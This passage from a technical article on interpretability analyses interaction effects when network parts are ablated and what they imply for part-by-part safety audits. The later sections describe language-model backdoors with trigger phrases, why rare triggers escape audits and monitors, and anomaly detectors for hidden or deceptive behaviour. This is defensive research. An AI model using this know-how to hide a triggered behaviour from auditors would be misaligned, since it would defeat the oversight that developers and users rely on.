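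Arora and colleagues found the same order, with h_AB mattering before h_ABC, in six other models with 3 to 24 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They also found it with days of the week and musical notes, and with hours in the two Llama models. In the Gemma models, the change was spread over several layers.

### Interactions as quantities the network uses

The months task shows that an interaction can be a definite quantity, such as the time between two dates, that the network represents at one layer and uses at a later one. In studies of ablated parts, an interaction can look more like an error term, because it is defined as whatever an additive model fails to predict. After layer 17 in the months task, the single-month terms were not needed, and discarding them along with the pairwise terms raised accuracy, perhaps because some of the discarded terms interfered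 with the answer.

Whether such a quantity counts as an interaction depends on how the experimenter describes the input. If we choose A and B − A at random, instead of A and B, we get the same prompts with the same probabilities. But the difference is now one of the inputs, so its effect counts as a single effect rather than an interaction.

The task is also a special case, because its answer follows an exact formula that depends on all three months by design. Most behaviours have no such formula, and each additional month multiplies the number of prompts by twelve.

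These results also don't measure how strongly the network's parts interact. The term h_AB is a pattern in the activation across many prompts, and one part or many could have produced it. Feucht and others had earlier linked this kind of arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B to a small set of MLP neurons at layer 18, where h_ABC becomes important. Arora and colleagues note the match but did not study individual neurons. An experimenter would have to ablate those neurons in combination to find out whether their effects are additive.

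## Lowering the share with better parts or added pairs

When interactions account for too much of the variance, experimenters can choose different parts, which can lower the interaction share. They can also add a term for each pair of parts to the additive model. This doesn't change the share, but it explains some of the variance that the additive model misses.

### The same activation in other directions

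Ma and colleagues tested whether SAE features are better parts than arbitrary directions. On each prompt, the 16 selected features contribute 16 vectors to the activation, and a mask determines which of them stay. The rotation test replaces these vectors with 16 mixtures:

new vectorⱼ = Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ × (vector of feature i)

Q is a random rotation matrix whose rows each add up to 1. The mixtures therefore span the same space as the original vectors and have the same sum. Keeping all 16 mixtures gives the original activation, and removing all 16 gives the same reduced activation as removing all 16 original vectors. Because Q is a rotation, random masks also produce activations with the same average and covariance, so the mixtures change which directions a mask removes together without making the ablation more severe overall.

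Suppose, for example, that the activation consists of three numbers and each of three features adds 3 to a different one. The behaviour score is the sum of ReLU(x − 2) over the three numbers. One rotation of the features gives the mixtures (−1, 2, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (2, 2, −1), which add up to (3, 3, 3), as the features do.

| Number of vectors kept | Score with features | Score with mixtures |
|---|---|---|
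| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each feature adds exactly 1, so the features' interaction share is 0. The mixtures' share is 4/29 (about 14%) at p = ½, because each ReLU receives input from all three switches. If the later units responded to mixtures of the three numbers instead, the mixtures could have the lower share.

Ma and colleagues drew eight rotations for each of 100 prompts in the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. SAE features had a lower median share than the mixtures in all 18. For verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. The mixtures' share was typically about twice as high, but the medians were close for number comparison in Mistral (0.065 against 0.066) and the naming task in Gemma (0.021 against 0.024). The features also had the lower share in all 33 comparisons across layers.

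These results show that the choice of directions affects the share, and that nearly linear later layers can't fully explain the features' low values. They don't show that SAE features are the best available parts, because random mixtures are a weak baseline. Each mixture blends many features, and nobody would propose it as an explanation. Comparing the features with neurons, or with directions chosen to minimise the share, would be a harder test.

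### Merging parts that interact

An experimenter can also merge interacting parts and control them with one switch. In the earlier example m₁ + m₂m₃, merging parts 2 and 3 lowered the share from 1/7 to 0. Merging every part leaves one part containing the whole network, and the share is then 0 whatever the network does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn of the same trivial solution for their method of learning parts from a network's weights, where one could declare the whole model a single component without decomposing anything.

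Merging parts loses information because a merged part has only two states. Suppose we merge A and B. If the score is A AND B, A OR B, or A alone, it is 1 when the merged part is on and 0 when it is off, so we can no longer tell these three cases apart. If the score is A XOR B, it is 0 in both states, so the merged part looks irrelevant even though ablating just A or just B would raise the score by 1.

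A less drastic option keeps the separate switches but allows any function of the switches within each group. The model then has a term for every set of parts inside a group, and leaves unexplained only

Σ Vₛ / V

where the sum runs over the sets S that no single group contains. This fraction can never exceed the original interaction share, whereas a shared switch sometimes raises the share. The price is a larger number of coefficients, shown here for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small:

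| Grouping | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 144 single heads | 145 |
| 72 pairs | 217 |
| 36 groups of four | 541 |
| 12 layers of 12 heads | 49,141 |
| One group | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

Parts that interact also have to be in the same group. Grouping by layer would miss an interaction between a head and its backup in a later layer. Putting the naming task's three name movers and eight backups into one group would capture the interactions among them, but the experimenter would first have to identify the backups and then describe 2,048 combinations of the 11 heads.

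### Parts trained to survive random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) learns its parts instead of taking heads or neurons as given. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. Each simple matrix is a part. A second network estimates the causal importance of every part on every input, a number g between 0 and 1. Training then repeats three steps:

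1. For each part, draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and multiply the part by g + (1 − g)r.
2. Run the network with these altered weights and measure how far its output moves from the original.
3. Adjust the parts and the importance estimates to reduce this difference, while a penalty pushes the importance estimates towards 0.

A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while a part with an importance of 0 can be set to any strength from fully off to fully on. The method therefore looks for parts that the network can do without, in any combination, on inputs where they aren't needed.

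Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version adds adversarial masks, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which 205 were important at a typical token.

Requiring that any combination can be ablated rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Otherwise, one could invent a separate part for each training example, fit it to reproduce the model's output on that example, and mark it as important only there. This decomposition would have no connection to how the model works, yet it would pass a test that removes all the unimportant parts together. It would fail a test that restores some of them. The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second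 input, keeping both sets should preserve both outputs.

However, this training doesn't directly lower the interaction share. Even if it succeeded perfectly, so that each unimportant part had a total index of 0 as long as the important parts stayed on, the important parts could still interact in any way. When a behaviour is the AND of two parts, both can have an importance of 1, and training never ablates either of them. When it is the OR of two parts, one can have an importance of 1 and its backup an importance of 0, because the output survives any change to the backup while the first part stays on.

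The method can reduce the number of parts that might interact on a given input, here from about 10,000 to 205. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that few parts would be ablatable if many were interacting. Their preliminary study of MLP neurons suggests that the parts interact more simply than in the worst case, though they consider this far from definitive.

Random ablation of the parts did much less damage than adversarial ablation. Random masks raised the prediction loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84. Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the original model (0 when the predictions are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore change the output drastically, but random masks rarely include them. An interaction share is also an average over random masks, so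 it can miss these combinations too.

### Adding a term for each pair

If the parts are already fixed, the simplest improvement is to model pairs:

g(m) ≈ b + Σ wᵢmᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ

For 16 SAE features, this adds 120 coefficients to the original 17. Ma and colleagues compared the two models on 150 prompts in each of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. These are the averages on held-out masks:

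| Measure | Additive model | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank fidelity | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Selection regret | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Wrong direction of change | 9.0% | 5.1% |

Selection regret is the gap between the best actual score and the actual score of the mask that the model ranks first, divided by the full range of scores. With the additive model, it averages 2.7%. The last row shows how often the model wrongly predicts whether a mask raises or lowers the score relative to the intact network.

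All three measures improved in all 18 combinations, but by different amounts. For verb agreement in Mistral, regret fell from 0.033 to 0.003. For number comparison in Gemma, the model with pairs still got the direction of change wrong for 10.7% of masks, down from 12.9%. Pairs accounted for only 28% of the estimated interaction share in that case, so most of the error came from larger sets or from fitting.

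The additive model already ranked masks well, and a theorem by Ma and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose we draw two random masks and compare their scores. If a model puts them in the wrong order, its error on the difference between the two scores must be at least as large as the difference itself. Large differences are therefore hard to get backwards. It follows that

ordering error ≤ interaction share

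for the best additive model. The ordering error is the fraction of all squared score differences that comes from wrongly ordered pairs of masks. A share of 4% guarantees an ordering error of at most 4%, and the measured errors were much smaller, between about 0.03% and 0.4%. Adding pairs is therefore most useful when an experimenter needs accurate scores, has to choose among the best masks, or is working with a high share. In Mistral, the additive model's regret was 0.009 on the tenth of prompts with the lowest shares and 0.047 on the tenth with the highest.

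A larger model might predict better because it has more coefficients. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 triple terms, chosen at random from the 560 possible. They fitted 50 of these control models for each prompt. The model with pairs ranked masks better than the median control in all 18 combinations.

This shows that the extra coefficients don't help by themselves. The controls had a larger ordering error than the plain additive model in all 18 combinations, probably because fitting 120 mostly useless coefficients to 256 masks adds error. The test is less informative about triples, because a random choice of 120 includes only about a fifth of them. If only a few three-way interactions were strong, it would usually miss most of them.

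### Nonlinear surrogates

Another option is to replace the additive model with a small neural network, which can learn interactions without a separate coefficient for each one. Researchers at Mila did this for COAR, the additive regression of Shah and colleagues, using a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection and adds up the results at each unit. In preliminary tests on image classifiers, the KAN predicted the effects of ablation more accurately than the additive model.

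The particle-physics study by Laatu and colleagues measured how well a KAN can fit, although it varied inputs rather than parts. For each particle jet, they fitted a KAN to 50,000 small random changes to the input and tested it on 10,000 others. For one-layer classifiers, the KAN explained nearly all the variance in the output. For eight-layer classifiers, it typically explained 99% for a transformer designed for particle physics but only 85% to 88% for a standard one, so a surrogate can miss interactions too.

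Both studies calculate interactions from the surrogate's mixed derivatives, which measure how the slope for one input changes with another. These derivatives need care if the surrogate was fitted only to masks that turn parts fully on or fully off. For example, the functions m₁m₂ and m₁²m₂ agree on all four masks, but at (1, 1) the mixed derivative of m₁m₂ is 1 and that of m₁²m₂ is 2. The masks can't determine which is right, because the derivative depends on how the surrogate fills in the values between 0 and 1. Computing Δ from the surrogate's predictions on actual masks avoids this problem. Laatu and colleagues avoided it by varying their inputs continuously.

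### Clear meaning, accurate reconstruction and additive effects

Researchers judge parts by several standards, and a set of parts can meet one without meeting the others:

- **Clear meaning**: a person can describe what the part responds to or does.
- **Accurate reconstruction**: the parts' contributions add up to the network's activation.
- **Additive effects**: the change in the score from ablating several parts is the sum of their separate effects.

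The name movers and their backups have a clear meaning, since they copy a name to the output, but their effects aren't additive. The rotated mixtures reconstruct exactly the same activation as the SAE features they replace, but usually interact more. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, even meaningless directions have additive effects.

Ma and colleagues compared reconstruction with additivity for six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. For each prompt, they measured the fraction of the activation's variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the estimated interaction share. They then correlated each with the errors of the additive model over 1,800 results per behaviour:

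| Behaviour | Reconstruction error and wrong direction | Share and wrong direction | Reconstruction error and regret | Share and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| The naming task | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how well the additive model predicted joint effects, so an SAE with lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily have features whose effects are closer to additive.

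However, the design of the experiment made this result more likely. Every mask left the unreconstructed part of the activation in place, so reconstruction error could not directly disturb the runs. The estimated share also comes from the same predictions and held-out masks as the two error measures, which makes some correlation likely. The correlations with the share were still modest, so the share does not determine how often an additive model will make a particular kind of mistake.

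### Are single neurons good parts?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that single MLP neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata cautions that the exact figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

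In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two unrelated facts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

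Both findings concern meaning. A neuron that reliably promotes "John" could still be one of several that do, any one of which is enough for the right answer. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. As with the MLPs in the naming task, this could reflect either redundancy or many small effects that add up.

Other work shows that few neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They ablated many neurons jointly, but they used one mask for each input and didn't test whether the effects of the remaining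 neurons add up. The 320 neurons kept per layer at each token form 51,040 pairs within each layer.

The number of pairs also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the fraction of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, and these form about 400 times as many pairs.

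## What the share means for a part-by-part audit

In a part-by-part audit, an auditor who finds each part harmless concludes that the whole network is harmless, on the assumption that it does nothing beyond the sum of its parts. The interaction share tests this assumption, but only on average over random masks.

### The argument and its premises

To make the argument precise, take a behaviour score that rises with harm, such as the logit of a harmful answer minus the logit of a refusal, and require it to stay below 0. With every part on, the score is

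g(intact) = b + Σ wᵢ + e(intact)

Here b is the additive model's constant, the wᵢ are its contributions, and e(intact) is its error on the all-ones mask. The first premise is about the contributions, and the second is that e(intact) is close to 0.

Even if the second premise holds exactly, parts that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose b is −5 and each of 16 parts contributes 0.4. No part comes close to making the score positive by itself, but together they raise it to 1.4. The auditor therefore needs a limit on the sum of the contributions as well as on each one. Across the 64,512 weight rows that Shah and colleagues ablated in GPT-2, an average contribution of 0.0001 would add up to about 6.5.

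The first premise also depends on how the auditor examines a part. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with a harmless backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

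Antoun and colleagues looked for SAE features that detect the trigger, then tested whether the same features control the language. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the control text. They trained several kinds of autoencoder. For the main kind, trained on data sampled from Gaperon's own training mixture, the best F1 at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.946 for both languages, but the features differed greatly in control:

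| Best result over these autoencoders | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts that switch language when a feature is added | 95% | 7% |
| Fall in triggered switching when the candidate features are ablated | 38 points | 2 points |

A feature can therefore reveal a hidden behaviour without controlling it. An auditor who examines what features respond to may reach a different conclusion from one who ablates them.

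### What a small share supports

The interaction share is the average of e² over random masks, divided by the variance V of the score. A small share therefore means the additive model is accurate on most masks.

A small interaction share also guarantees a small ordering error. The bound of Ma and colleagues, described earlier, implies that the pairs of masks the best additive model puts in the wrong order contribute at most that share of the sum of squared score differences over all pairs.

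This bound limits how often large mistakes occur. The squared difference between the scores of two random masks averages 2V, and each wrongly ordered pair whose scores differ by at least t standard deviations has a squared difference of at least t²V. Such pairs are therefore at most a fraction 2 × share / t² of all pairs. With a share of 4%, at most 2% of pairs are both in the wrong order and two or more standard deviations apart. By similar reasoning, the additive model is off by one standard deviation or more on at most 4% of masks.

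These guarantees are useful for ranking many possible edits, or for predicting what happens when a random half of the features is missing. An audit, however, has to be accurate for the intact network, which corresponds to a single mask.

### The intact network is one mask

Suppose there are 16 parts and p = ½, and the score jumps by ten standard deviations when all 16 parts are on. Only one mask in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 has every part on, so the jump adds about 10²/65,536, or 0.15%, to the variance. A share of 4% would rise to about 4.1%. Estimates for a single prompt vary by more than that between samples of masks, so nobody would notice the increase.

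The additive model's error on a mask with probability q can be as large as √(share/q) standard deviations. With 16 parts at p = ½, the intact network is a single mask with probability 2⁻¹⁶, so a share of 4% allows an error of up to 51 standard deviations there. The share therefore puts almost no limit on the model's error for the intact network.

Raising the retention probability p helps when there are few parts. At p = 0.9, a random mask keeps all 16 parts 18.5% of the time, so a share of 4% limits the error on the intact network to 0.46 standard deviations. With 144 heads, p would have to be about 0.99 for a similar limit.

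A simpler, direct check is for the auditor to run the intact network once and compare its score with the additive prediction. This measures e(intact) exactly, but only for the input used in that run.

### Inputs the auditor does not have

An auditor cannot run a model on every input, so examining its parts is attractive as a possible way to predict what it would do on untested inputs. The interaction share offers little help with this because it describes the model's behaviour on the prompts in the sample.

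Like a rare mask, a rare input can change the score a lot but barely affect the variance. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger that raises the score by ten standard deviations. Across all prompts, this adds about 0.01% to the variance. The median share per prompt doesn't change, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including a triggered one.

A backdoor can work reliably even when its triggers are rare in the training data. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the data mixture that Antoun and colleagues sampled to match Gaperon's training, yet the triggers work up to 99% of the time.

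Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain why such a mechanism can leave normal behaviour unchanged. Small changes to a network's weights in some directions damage its performance on ordinary data, while changes in other directions hardly affect it. A hidden mechanism that relied on the sensitive directions would reduce ordinary accuracy, and standard tests would probably catch it, so one that escapes those tests must lie mostly in the insensitive directions. Measurements on ordinary inputs, including the interaction share, can then look the same with or without it.

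### What a large share changes

When a large share of a model's behaviour depends on interactions, a list of separate contributions is a poor description of how the parts behave together. Harmless entries in the list are therefore weak evidence that the whole model is harmless, but a large share doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. The auditor's next options depend on how many parts each interaction involves.

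Ma and colleagues' results for copying a repeated name in GPT-2 small illustrate the difference:

| Layer | Interaction share | Part of it due to pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 34% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 95% |

At layer 10, an auditor could account for nearly all the interaction by examining the 120 pairs of 16 features. At layer 4, pairs explain much less of it, although fitting error probably makes their contribution look smaller than it is. Sixteen parts form 65,399 sets of three or more, so checking them all would be as much work as running every mask.

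If a few small groups contain most of the interaction, the auditor can judge each group as a unit and apply the harm limit to its joint effect. But if the interaction is spread over large sets, the auditor may learn very little from judging small groups. As an extreme case, suppose the score is 1 when an odd number of 16 parts are on and 0 otherwise. At p = ½, every group of up to 15 parts has an average effect of zero, whichever of its parts are on.

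A large share also doesn't prove that additive rankings are useless, because the share gives only an upper bound on the ordering error. In the steering experiment, the additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, but its ordering error was 14%. Adding pairs reduced the ordering error to 6%.

### Do important interactions show up in single parts?

Simple examples show that an important interaction can involve parts that don't look important separately. This makes auditing much harder, because an auditor who examines only combinations of the top-ranked parts can miss such interactions. For inputs, Butler and colleagues found that in more than 80% of cases, important interactions involved words or image patches that also looked important separately.

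The table gives a single part's leave-one-out drop and its average effect when each of the other parts is on half the time.

| The score is 1 when | Leave-one-out drop | Average effect at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 parts are on (AND) | 1 | 0.5 |
| At least one of 2 parts is on (OR) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one of 2 parts is on (XOR) | −1 | 0 |
| All of 16 parts are on | 1 | 0.00003 |
| At least one of 16 parts is on | 0 | 0.00003 |

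The average effects of the XOR's parts are zero, but leave-one-out ablation detects the XOR. The average effects are also nonzero at other retention probabilities, such as p = 0.75, where each part's is −0.5. Leave-one-out ablation misses the OR of two parts, but random masks detect it. An auditor who uses both measurements will find all of the first four patterns.

Both measurements miss the last pattern, in which any one of 16 parts is enough. Dormant backups are hard to find for the same reason, and Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single parts in the intact network is guaranteed to reveal them. The auditor has to ablate a whole group, or ablate some parts first and then test the others.

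Gong and colleagues also measured the error from leaving the backups out of an account of the naming task. They kept only the heads in the account, ablated the three name movers, and compared the drop in the naming score with the drop in the full network. The two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

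The same method was used in eight other models to choose heads that continue repeated sequences. In all eight, adding these heads made the account more complete than adding random heads did, but in only five did it beat a stronger baseline, which was adding the model's next-ranked heads of the same type.

### Backdoors that single-part scores can locate

Despite these limits, single-part scores have helped researchers remove hidden behaviours. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which half of the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to test images reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 37%.

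To find the filters responsible, they took ten images, each with and without the square, and fitted an additive model to the effects of random ablations on each version. They then compared each filter's average contribution on the two sets of images, dividing the difference by its standard error. Finally, they ablated the 25 filters, about 1% of the network, that did the most damage on images with the square relative to those without it. Accuracy on images with the square rose from 37% to 84%, while accuracy on normal images changed by no more than one percentage point.

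The additive model worked here even though interactions were probably substantial. The earlier estimate was that interactions accounted for about 43% of the variance in a classifier of the same design trained on the same kind of images. The edit needed only a good ranking of the filters, and Shah and colleagues tested the result by ablating all 25 together. But they already knew the trigger, so the experiment shows only that additive scores can locate a known backdoor.

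Single attention heads can matter too. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced one head's attention pattern with equal attention to every position up to the current one. Replacing the pattern in individual heads in critical layers cut the backdoor's success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the type of trigger. A single ablation can have this effect if the behaviour depends on one route through the network and no other part takes over its role.

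Some defences use such measurements to audit a network part by part. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) classifies heads as safe or suspicious by their importance and by how similar their attention patterns are to those of other heads. It compares heads with one another because a trigger can make many of them attend to the same tokens.

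A backdoor can also use parts that the model needs for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that most of the heads carrying the trigger's effect in Gaperon also encode the output language in normal use. An auditor who examined one of these heads on ordinary text would correctly conclude that it helps the model write in French. The unwanted behaviour comes from the connection between the trigger and these heads, and removing them could also damage the model's normal French.

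### New interactions as a warning sign

Interactions might also help an auditor detect hidden behaviour. MacLeod and colleagues imagine developers who measure the effects of a model's inputs or parts on closely supervised data, then repeat the measurements after release. Small changes in the sizes of these effects may come from an ordinary change in the data, but if two parts interact that never did before, the model is doing something qualitatively different. They suggest that deception could appear as a surprising interaction between parts that reason about the outcomes overseers will check.

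They argue for this but report no experiment. Interactions also vary between harmless prompts, so a monitor would have to distinguish suspicious interactions from normal variation. In Ma and colleagues' data, for example, a different selection of naming prompts halved the median share. Estimating the interactions could take hundreds of runs for each input.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a related idea using single-part effects. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named one kind of character and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. They then trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers, as examples of normal behaviour, and tested whether the detectors could identify prompts where the faulty rule applied.

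One group of detectors used the estimated effect of ablating each attention head. The best of these ranked a faulty-rule prompt as more unusual than a normal one 85% of the time for Mistral 7B and 73% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B (chance is 50%). Detectors that used activations did about as well. Most detectors worked well on arithmetic, but for Llama their average was close to chance on questions about sentiment and city populations, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for both. No detector worked for every model and task. These experiments didn't measure interactions, so they neither support nor refute MacLeod and colleagues' proposal.

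Lyons Keenan and colleagues had more success with a method that treats the network as a whole. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the model handles the new input normally, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on some of the trusted examples. A low correlation suggests an unusual mechanism. The method ranked triggered inputs as more unusual than normal ones at least 98% of the time for several kinds of language-model backdoor, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations. It needs trusted examples, and it can't reveal a backdoor until a triggered input arrives.

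### An audit in five steps

An audit that accounts for interactions could proceed in this order:

1. Declare the parts, the ablation and the behaviour score, along with the highest acceptable score and the largest acceptable error in the additive prediction.
2. Estimate the interaction share at two or more retention probabilities, including a high one.
3. Run the intact network and compare its score with the additive prediction.
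4. Ablate each part alone, then in groups, and then with other parts already off.
5. Test the whole model on a wide range of inputs and in the system where people will use it.

Suppose an auditor applies this to 16 parts and a prompt that the model should refuse. The score is the logit of a harmful answer minus the logit of a refusal. The auditor requires it to stay below 0, allows no part to contribute more than 1.5, and accepts an error of up to 1 in the additive prediction. Unknown to the auditor, the score is

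g = −3 + (m₁ − m₂ + m₃ − m₄ + … + m₁₅ − m₁₆) + 6J

where J is 1 if parts 1 to 8 are all on and at least one of parts 9 and 10 is on, and 0 otherwise.

At p = 0.9, the interaction share is 29%, and parts 1, 3, 5 and 7 each contribute 3.8, well above the limit. At p = ½, the results look reassuring because the share is 2.5% and no part contributes more than 1.04. A sample can miss even this small share, since only three of the 1,024 masks make J equal to 1. A sample of 384 masks has a 32% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimated share is 0.

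The third step reveals the problem in one run. The best additive model at p = ½ predicts a score of −2.8 for the intact network, but the actual score is +3, which means the network is more likely to give the harmful answer than to refuse. The error of 5.8 shows that the parts' separate contributions can't explain why.

In the fourth step, ablating any one of parts 1 to 8 lowers the score by 5 or 7. The drops add up to 48, but ablating all eight parts together lowers the score by only 6, so each single ablation removes the same jump. Parts 9 and 10 still look unimportant, since ablating part 9 lowers the score by 1 and ablating part 10 raises it by 1. The auditor therefore also tests the 28 pairs among the remaining eight parts. With part 9 already off, ablating part 10 lowers the score by 5, so each can substitute for the other, and ablating only one would not have removed the harmful behaviour.

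These four steps take about 800 runs, all on one prompt. If the jump also required a trigger phrase, the score on every ordinary prompt could be exactly additive, and the model would pass all four steps. The fifth step therefore needs tests designed to find triggers, as well as random prompts. If 3,000 random prompts produce no harmful answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of similar prompts would produce one, but this bound does not apply to prompts chosen by an attacker.

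Finally, the model is itself one part of a larger system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditing components such as models, filters and databases separately misses what they do in combination. They describe a workplace support chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, another service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report about a moment of stress. An auditor has to test the components together to find a failure like this.
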